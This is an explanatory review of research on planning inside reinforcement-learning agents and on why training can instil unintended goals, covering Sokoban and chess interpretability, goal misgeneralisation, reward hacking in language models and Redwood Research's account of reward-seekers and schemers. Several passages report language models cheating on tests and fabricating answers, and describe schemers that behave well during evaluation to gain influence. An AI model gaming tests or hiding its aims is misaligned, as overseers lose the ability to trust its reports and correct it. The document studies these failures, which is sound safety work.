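Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. They used a policy gradient method and didn't give the networks a model of the game's rules or a program for searching through moves. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

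"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (2019) tested neural networks on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The best network had three layers and ran through them three times before each move. It stored its activations in grids that matched the layout of the board, applied the same calculation at every square, and carried the activations over to the next move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels, while two networks with planning built into their design solved 84 and 56 per cent. Its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent when it was tested with seven boxes instead of the four used in training.

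Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty, with no change to the board and no further training. A simpler recurrent network, without the grids, did not improve when made to wait. This suggests that the agent's network was working towards a solution during the pause. But Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour rather than by inner workings, and a complicated set of heuristics might also benefit from extra computation.

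### Reading a plan and then changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They guessed that, for each square, the network would store the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. If the agent would never do one of these, the network would store "never" instead of a direction.

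To check, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict some fact from a network's activations. Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square in one layer and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Similar probes that received the raw board instead of activations did far worse. The network had therefore computed something about its future moves that wasn't easy to read off the board.

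The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the first route was blocked, and the arrows switched to a longer one before the agent moved. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait. The network also formed plans in levels unlike those in training, including some where walls appeared or vanished.

These results show that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it. A probe could succeed by picking up a by-product of the real decision process, so Bush and colleagues edited the activations. A trained probe supplies a pattern for each of its answers, and adding that pattern at a square makes the network represent that answer there. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" along the short route and a pattern pointing into the long one.

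Without the edits, the agent took the short route. With edits to the last layer, it solved 98.8 per cent of the levels by walking the long way round, and 80.6 per cent of a second set by pushing a box the long way round. Random patterns of similar size produced the same detours in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases respectively. Such experiments need a control because, as the 27.8 per cent rate shows, an edit can sometimes change an agent's route simply by disrupting the agent.

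In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on much harder levels. Their probe for box movements was right more than 90 per cent of the time even 50 steps ahead. They also trained probes for other facts and tested whether editing each one changed the agent's next action as intended. The prediction scores here are F1 scores, which reach 100 if a probe finds every case and raises no false alarms.

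| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Edits that had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86 | 49% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72 | 7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74 | 6% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54 | 5% |

The edits give almost no support to the idea that the agent first chooses a box and then works out how to move it, though the prediction scores alone might suggest this. But a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations at only one square, so the rest of the network still held information that contradicted the edit. Edits also tended to fail when the new push would trap a box. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it produced any alternative push that didn't trap the box, the success rate for box movements rose from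 49 to 82.5 per cent.

In most cases, when researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it formed a better one and followed it, so the edits had changed the agent's route without changing its goal.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. Each layer has 32 grids of activations, called channels. In many of them, a high value at a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The earlier probes had mixed these path channels with others that merely correlated with them, which helps explain why edits based on those probes worked less well.

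The network starts by marking short stretches of path next to boxes and targets. Each pass through the layers extends these stretches, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases it, leaving room for an alternative path. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, had the same components.

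To test how much the agent depends on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this for the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference wasn't due to the number of channels.

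This is a form of Popperian testing, since the network eliminates bad routes in its activations rather than on the board. It is less clear whether this amounts to search. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network assigned a value to each complete plan and compared the values. They found none, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in that way. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the competition between stretches of path works much like a comparison of values, and that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that searches using an objective of its own.

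The network fits that definition only partly. It represents where the targets are, and its paths grow from them. Its training reward penalised every step, but its path activations don't encode route length. The agent tends to take short routes because all paths grow at a limited speed, so shorter ones usually connect first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Saying that the agent prefers short routes would predict most of its behaviour correctly, but that preference results only from which path connects first.

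The agent also learned to gain time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its score. In the 2024 experiments, the plan's F1 score was 51 at the start of these loops, compared with 68 at similar moments outside them, and it improved faster during the loops. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the loops. No reward term encouraged circling, and the step penalty discouraged it, but circling could increase the total reward by preventing fatal mistakes.

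### A maze solver with more than one goal

The Sokoban edits changed an agent's route, whereas Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried to change an agent's destination in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a small region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes towards the top-right corner.

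A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues noticed that 11 of these channels became active at the location of the cheese. To check what the 11 channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze, then looked at the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. That move changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

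They then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit specified only a place, and the rest of the network supplied the moves for getting there. This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour is steered by an internal representation of an outcome, since an agent that only stored fixed reactions to the maze would not need one.

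The edits gave incomplete control, though. Some places were much harder to send the agent to, especially those far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

The network also did not have one settled goal. Three distances involving the cheese predicted whether the agent would go to it with 82.4 per cent accuracy, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent that compared route lengths would have little reason to respond to straight-line distance, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. The result fits an agent that is drawn to cheese when it is nearby.

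Other edits also suggest that the network doesn't weigh the two goals on one scale. Mini and colleagues recorded how adding cheese to a maze changed the activations. Subtracting that change made the agent seek cheese less, but adding it a second time didn't make it seek cheese more. Adding a similar pattern for the corner strengthened the pull of the corner, but subtracting the pattern didn't weaken that pull. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

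### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores many possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied how the network alone chooses a move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker network did not, assuming that simple heuristics would not be enough to solve them.

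A typical puzzle has a winning move, a reply and a follow-up. The researchers changed a small detail of the position, such as one pawn, so that the network no longer rated the winning move highly. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original one. When they copied the square where the follow-up move would land, the network gave the correct first move a much lower probability. The average drop was equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square was less than a third as big on the scale they used. A probe of the network's activations also predicted the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of a network with random weights.

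*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. How much it does this varies greatly between positions.

Jenner and colleagues explain that this network learned by supervised training to imitate the results of tree search in an earlier model's games. It didn't learn by playing and being rewarded, so these results are weaker evidence about trial and error than the Sokoban ones. The hand-written search had already tried out continuations and selected among them, so the network had planned moves to copy. The results show that a network can absorb part of a search procedure by imitation, but not that reward alone would have produced it.

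### Heuristics that override a plan

The chess network can also compute the right move but output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have output if its calculation had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different one. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed look-ahead working much as usual in these puzzles. In 97 per cent of them, the network's separate output estimating the chance of winning also favoured the winning move.

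Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that its last layers increasingly favour safe play. When they edited the activations to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way, but failed some others it had solved before. They also ran the original tree search on these positions, and it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move. Training on such positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the right answer, but they had probably not come up. A habit that works in ordinary games overrode a correct plan in an unusual one, much as overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

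Networks may solve some tasks that seem to call for a general procedure without using one. Nikankin and colleagues (2025, cited in Sandmann and colleagues) found that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, none of which is a general method for adding or multiplying. Sokoban agents also seem to use some heuristics alongside their path channels to choose moves. It is therefore more useful to ask what produced a particular decision than whether a network as a whole plans or reacts.

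### Learning within an episode

The networks described so far can respond to a new board but, like the walker, would keep behaving the same way if their reward changed. An agent that observes and remembers its rewards can adapt when they change, even with frozen weights.

Suppose that one of two levers pays out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and that the better lever is chosen at random for each episode of ten pulls. An agent that ignores its winnings averages 0.50 payouts per pull. An agent that repeats a lever after a payout and switches otherwise averages 0.79, because from the second pull onwards it is on the better lever 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning over many episodes will favour weights that produce the second behaviour, and those weights amount to a small learning rule.

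Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) studied meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They used one learning algorithm to train a recurrent network and found that the network's activity then implemented a second, which could be quite different from the first. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls these the outer loop and the inner loop. The outer loop slowly changes the network's weights, while the inner loop works through its activations and so continues when the weights are frozen. The paper describes earlier work in which inner loops learned to balance trying new options against using known ones, and to adjust their own learning rates.

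DeepMind (2018) froze the weights of such an agent and reported that it still adapted quickly to tasks with different rules. The company proposed that dopamine similarly trains a network in the brain's prefrontal cortex, which then learns by itself. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes supporting evidence from Hattori and colleagues, who found that learning across sessions depended on changes to synapses in part of this region, while learning within a session depended on the region's ongoing activity.

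In Dennett's terms, the outer loop has produced a Skinnerian creature, which can try actions and repeat what works without further training. It need not be a Popperian creature, which tests actions in its head before trying them. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on navigation-like tasks modelled on experiments with rodents. The network stored intermediate results in its memory as it went and retrieved them when it had to choose. Its strategies matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning.

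*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) gives a more modest description of the inner loop. It says such an agent can be seen as acting optimally in a single, partly observed environment, where the hidden part is the current task. On this view, the lever-pulling agent is finding out which lever is good in a world it already knows how to handle. That would explain why these agents adapt well to tasks related to their training, but it gives no reason to expect them to adapt to unrelated ones.

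### Language models

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can also learn from reward within an episode when its input includes earlier attempts and their scores. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that language models are in-context reinforcement learners. It cites earlier work in which a pretrained model improved at lever problems whose best options were the opposite of those in its training, so it can't simply have remembered the answers. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that a model given a plain list of attempts and rewards does something closer to imitating examples. If most of the attempts scored badly, an imitator would copy them anyway, while a reinforcement learner would avoid them.

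Developers can also train this ability directly. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the full record of its earlier episodes when the task restarts under the same rules. The agent can use this record to improve from one episode to the next without changing its weights.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) identified features inside a Llama model that track the temporal difference error, which is the gap between the value a learner expected and the sum of the reward it got and the value it now expects. The researchers removed these features to test whether the model uses them. But Llama learned from text, so even finding a complete mechanism for temporal difference learning in it would not show that reinforcement learning had built that mechanism.

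Evidence about planning in language models is harder to generalise than evidence about Sokoban agents. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that existing explanations of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works hold only for the prompts studied, while their own analysis of a Sokoban agent's weights applies to every board.

Language models trained to reason can also do Popperian testing in text, trying out ideas in writing before they answer. Bush and colleagues compare how their agent revises its routes to how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, corrects itself partway through its reasoning. Anyone can read a plan written this way, but reading it, like reading a probe, doesn't establish whether the plan determines the answer. To find out, a researcher would have to change the plan and see whether the answer changes.

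### From puzzles to walking robots

Sokoban favours planning because an early mistake can make a level unsolvable. Without extra time, the agent failed some levels that it could otherwise solve, and in those it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. There are also far too many possible levels for an agent to memorise their solutions. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on large sets did, probably because a varied set includes easier levels to start from.

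The design of the network also matters. Grids that match the board let each square send information to its neighbours, and repeated passes let the network extend a path. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grids with ordinary recurrent layers, the solve rate dropped from 99 to 74 per cent. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network that made only one pass per move and in one with no recurrence, so repeated passes are not essential. They found such evidence in a simplified Pac-Man game too, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

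None of these experiments examined a walking robot, and walking on flat ground has little in common with Sokoban. The walker receives a new observation 125 times a second and can correct many small errors at the next one. Predicting several steps ahead would add little reward, so training would only weakly favour a network that did so. A course with gaps is a better place to look for plans, because a badly placed foot can make the next jump impossible, and the walker that Heess and colleagues trained could detect the ground up to eight metres ahead.

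The methods used on Sokoban could test whether that walker plans. A researcher could train a probe on the walker's activations to predict where its foot will land two strides ahead, and compare it with a probe that sees only the walker's raw observations. If the first probe did much better, the researcher could then edit the activations to represent a landing place slightly further on. A walker that used this information as part of a plan should lengthen its earlier strides to reach the new spot. If its strides stayed the same, or it simply stumbled, the experiment would give no evidence of a plan.

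## Why the same training success can produce different goals

Even if the probe experiment showed that the walker plans two strides ahead, we still wouldn't know whether it was planning to cover ground or only to keep striding. Both aims lead to the same reward on an ordinary track, and the training program updates the policy using only that reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues that, in learning systems generally, two settings of a network's weights can score equally well on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. Which one training finds depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it learns most readily.

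The replicator equation leads to the same conclusion. If motives $i$ and $j$ earn average rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, then after $T$ rounds of the multiply-and-rescale rule their shares stand in the ratio

$$\frac{w_i(T)}{w_j(T)} = \frac{w_i(0)}{w_j(0)}\; e^{(r_i - r_j)T}$$

When two motives earn the same reward, the exponential equals one, so if one motive was more likely than the other before training, it remains more likely afterwards.

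All this shows that an unintended goal can survive training. It gives no estimate of how often one will, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the reward favours the wrong behaviour

Training sometimes goes wrong simply because the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. This is called specification gaming, and Sims's toppling towers are one example. The boat that circled for points is another, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by finishing it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more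 than human players.

An agent that tried to finish the race would have scored less than the one in the lagoon, so training selected against the goal the designers intended. This failure was therefore not due to underdetermination.

Ten years later, specification gaming is common in language models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. It also cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. An auditing model judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up 63 per cent of its successful solutions instead of working them out.

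Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tried to find out how much reinforcement learning contributes to specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model has to complete a batch of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. According to the prompt, a loose check will look for a correctly formatted answer to every task. A model games this setting if it makes up an answer for the missing task and doesn't mention the empty file.

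They then compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the rate of gaming was higher after training, by 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged over the models, it rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits the training, since much of it was coding and mathematics. Some of the increase probably reflects ability rather than inclination, because the models before training sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat at it.

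None of these tests updated the models, so they did not reinforce cheating. If flawed rewards taught a model to cheat during training, it carried the habit over to the tests. A flawed reward can therefore explain where a behaviour came from, but we also need to know how the behaviour generalises.

### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of generalisation alone. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of it in trained agents. Its best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The agent trained on 100,000 different computer-generated levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

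The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, because the agent received it for reaching the coin, wherever the coin was. During training, running right had been an equally good way to get that reward.

The coin did have some effect. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would reach it by accident, and their agent reached it slightly more often. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further.

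Running to the end could also reflect different aims, such as reaching the wall or moving right. To tell these apart, the researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference. The policy and the predictions that had helped to train it thus responded to different things, neither of which was the coin.

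The boat scored well on the reward as written, but the CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin had moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can happen at once. For example, a boat could learn to circle for points and keep circling after someone had removed the targets.

Shah and colleagues found an example in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. During training, a partner often visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits, but the agent was also trained separately to predict the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. When Shah and colleagues supplied a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully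 past the obstacles, losing points as it went, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

They contrast this with a test in which they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a failure of capability, which is usually less harmful because an agent that does nothing useful scores about zero, while scoring well below zero takes some competence.

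### How often the coin has to move

The 2 per cent figure from CoinRun might suggest that a little variety is enough to fix the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed that this depends on the task. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, and that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the intended goal from a substitute. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

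$$\text{average shortfall} \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha$$

Real training stops short of the best possible average. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of that average, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, a policy with entirely the wrong goal can pass as fully trained.

They tested this on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training taught the mouse to seek it elsewhere only if about 10 per cent of the levels placed it elsewhere. In a task with keys and chests, about 10 per cent of the levels also had to differ from the usual pattern. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

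Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing which levels the agent trains on. A second program, called the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls furthest below the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high exactly on the levels where the cheese has moved, so the adversary supplies more of them. The researchers prove that a policy which comes close to minimising its worst-case regret can't have this problem. In the corner maze, every version of the method they tried succeeded when the cheese was moved in 1 per cent of levels.

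The proof assumes a perfect adversary, but real adversaries have to estimate regret. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent rarely did well on the informative levels, so one version of the method underestimated how well an agent could do on them and performed worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a program that can generate a level with the cheese somewhere else, and a reward that is still correct in that level. Its main advantage is that nobody has to guess the substitute goal in advance.

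### Goals or reflexes

One could object that these agents have no goals at all, and so can't have the wrong ones. The CoinRun agent may have learned to press right and jump when something is in the way. If so, it kept a reflex that earned reward in training, which is a more ordinary fault than pursuing the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues avoid the objection by defining goals in terms of behaviour. In their sense, a system has a goal if it performs some non-trivial task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task. This definition makes goal misgeneralisation easy to identify, but a demonstration of it then gives little evidence of what the system would do if its usual methods stopped working.

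Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter criterion. They test whether an agent's path is better explained by the agent heading for some target or by a fixed rule linking what it faces to what it does. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a target-seeker, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered until it met a memorised route. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the fixed rules could respond only to the type of square directly ahead. More elaborate rules would be a much stronger alternative explanation. The calculation also becomes impractical in larger environments, so it can't settle the question for CoinRun.

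The experiment with the misleading partner is close to a devaluation test. Unlike the walker, this agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect that following no longer earned reward. It kept following, as the overtrained rats kept pressing. That looks more like a habit than a desire to reach the right spheres or even to earn reward.

The objection is weaker for the maze solver that Mini and colleagues studied, which headed for a new place when they edited a single activation. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also provide some behavioural evidence. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes, one object at a time, so the agents never had to choose between objects. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different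 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ depended only on the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula for human choices between video clips. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the object an agent would favour in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among things they had never had to compare. But a moth that flies to the brighter of two lamps would also pass this test, so consistency doesn't rule out attraction to a cue.

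Whether an agent has a goal or only reflexes matters most when someone improves it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a model of the world and a faulty model of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world makes the policy less clumsy, but also better at pursuing the wrong goal. A policy made of reflexes would not improve in this way, because it has no goal to pursue.

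### How a motive gets itself selected

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described the behavioral selection model, a way of predicting which motives will remain after training. The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI system that affects its behaviour. A litter-collecting robot might contain the pattern "if there is litter near the centre of view, grab it". A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions would change without it.

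During reinforcement learning, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to select that pattern. In this scheme, a motive is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. Like Dennett's intentional stance, the scheme describes behaviour and doesn't require any part of the network to look like a belief or a desire.

The forecast comes from a diagram of causes and effects. For a coding agent, the diagram starts with what the agent writes, which determines how many tests its code passes and what score its answer gets from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human ratings. The reward is the sum of these two numbers. A higher reward gives the patterns behind the agent's actions more influence over the system that the company releases. After release, that influence has further effects, such as long-term power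 or, in the standard example, a large number of paperclips.

A motive can aim at different points along this chain and still lead to the best-rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls a motive fitness-seeking if it aims at selection itself or at a close cause of selection. The most familiar type of fitness-seeker is the reward-seeker. Schemers aim at something that comes after selection. For example, a schemer that wants paperclips needs influence first, so it earns reward during training to gain that influence. The remaining possibility is a mixture of narrow drives, such as one to make tests pass and another to write what the reward model scores highly. Neither drive would be enough alone, but with the right balance between them the agent does everything a reward-seeker would do.

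| Motive | What it aims at | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | High reward on the current task | Acts as though something were still scoring it |
| Influence-seeker (another fitness-seeker) | Keeping its influence over the system | Behaves well enough to stay in use |
| Schemer | Something that influence makes possible | Gathers power when it can do so safely |
| Mixture of narrow drives | Passing tests, pleasing the reward model and so on | Depends on the drives, and may resemble training |

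Training can favour a goal that correlates with reward, then select against it as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. As long as it can raise that number only by passing tests, training favours it as much as an agent that wants reward itself. If it learns to edit the log file, it can get a high number without earning any reward, and training will select against it.

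*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later note, stresses that all the fittest motives produce the same behaviour in training, including cheating wherever cheating is rewarded. Seeing a model cheat on a test therefore isn't enough to tell which motive is responsible. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Researchers, including Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), have started to measure reward-seeking directly.

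### Why the intended motive may lose

The table omits the motive that developers want because a flawed reward makes that motive less than maximally fit. Suppose that each programming task comes with ten tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. An agent that writes correct code passes nine and earns 0.9, while an agent that adds a special case for the faulty test earns 1.0. If the honest motive starts with a 99 per cent share and the other with 1 per cent, the ratio formula gives them equal shares after about 46 rounds.

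Developers can close this gap by fixing the test so that correct code earns full marks. Alternatively, they can tell the model during training to pass every test exactly as written, so that special-casing the faulty test counts as following instructions. This second method, called inoculation prompting, aims to stop training from favouring disobedience without trying to stop the special-casing itself.

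The figure of 46 rounds also assumes that the agent sometimes tries the special case. Many models probably finish training without trying some of the available cheats. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore don't expect powerful systems to have perfectly fit motives. They compare their method to Bayesian reasoning, which combines evidence with a prior, an estimate of how likely each possibility was before seeing that evidence. In the ratio formula, the starting shares correspond to the prior and the exponential to the evidence.

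For language models, much of the prior comes from pretraining, which supplies human-like habits and may make the intended motive easy to find. A single aim that applies everywhere might take fewer weights to represent than a long list of drives, and this would favour fitness-seekers and schemers. But narrow drives need less computation, because an agent can act on them without working out how an action leads to reward.

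One argument for expecting schemers rather than fitness-seekers is that almost any long-term aim could lead a model to scheme, whereas few aims are closely tied to being selected by training. But counting possible aims shows little without some reason to think that networks are about equally likely to learn each one. Redwood Research argues, in favour of fitness-seekers, that a schemer needs an extra step, roughly "earn reward only while this serves my real aim". If earning reward never conflicts with that aim during training, the step is never used and may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

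Varied training should make mixtures of narrow drives less likely. When an agent meets a new type of task, its existing narrow drives may not fit, while a general motive such as reward-seeking can help straight away. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 attempt to formalise this intuition with simple mathematical models, finds that a general motive's advantage depends on whether an improvement made on one task carries over to others. It also adds the idea of learnability, which is that a motive that earns little reward at first could still win if it improves quickly, for example because thinking about the reward leads an agent to try more effective strategies. If developers use only a few types of reward, though, a handful of narrow drives might cover all of them.

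### Selection by developers

Companies also test a model before releasing it, and may retrain it if they dislike what they find. This adds a second round of selection, which often favours different behaviour from the reward. One proposed check is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model control of its own training in a sealed environment and watch what it does. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers might then decide not to release it. An influence-seeker or a schemer would have reason to behave well, because misbehaving could prevent its release.

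Such a test is useful the first time. But Redwood Research warns that if developers keep retraining until the model passes, they may only replace a visible reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that no longer believes the offer. To avoid this, developers would have to keep some tests out of the retraining loop and accept that the model may keep failing them. A company racing its competitors may be unwilling to do that.

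### When the order of training matters

The behavioral selection model leaves out several influences that its proposers consider important. It mostly assumes that a system understands its situation, but a schemer that can't tell a test from a real opportunity may get caught. The later note adds that reflection might be the main cause of an advanced system's motives, and that systems with lasting memories might pass motives to one another, as human cultures do. Both processes could change motives after training ends.

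Path dependence is a more basic difficulty, because it affects training itself. The diagram covers one episode and shows which motives would do best in it, but what an agent tries in that episode depends on its earlier training. An agent that is penalised for a crude cheat early on may stop cheating altogether, and so never discover a subtler cheat that would have been rewarded. In that case training never reinforces the fittest motive, and Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model won't be much help.

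Brown and Young ran a small experiment on how much training history affects an agent's values. Of their 108 agents, 96 learned to find one object and then trained on a second. These agents kept values from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new object's other feature less than it otherwise would have.

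Suppose that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and that training raises both equally until the total reaches 10.

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red ring only | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When the second stage begins, red is already worth 5, so training only has to divide another 5 between red and ring. The agent ends up valuing its old target, the red cross, at 12.5 and its new target, the red ring, at 10. Reversing the order of training would reverse the preference, but agents trained in either order would easily find the red ring or the red cross if it were the only object in the maze.

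The real agents learned some features faster than others, and they usually relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their maze agent, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Both teams used broadly similar image-processing networks, so a general label such as "shape bias" is a poor guide to which substitute goal a particular agent will learn.

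Brown and Young's equations, which had 57 adjustable numbers shared across all the agents, predicted the agents' preferences well. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the equations also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents. If that held more widely, a forecast based on the complete list of training tasks could be useful even without their order.

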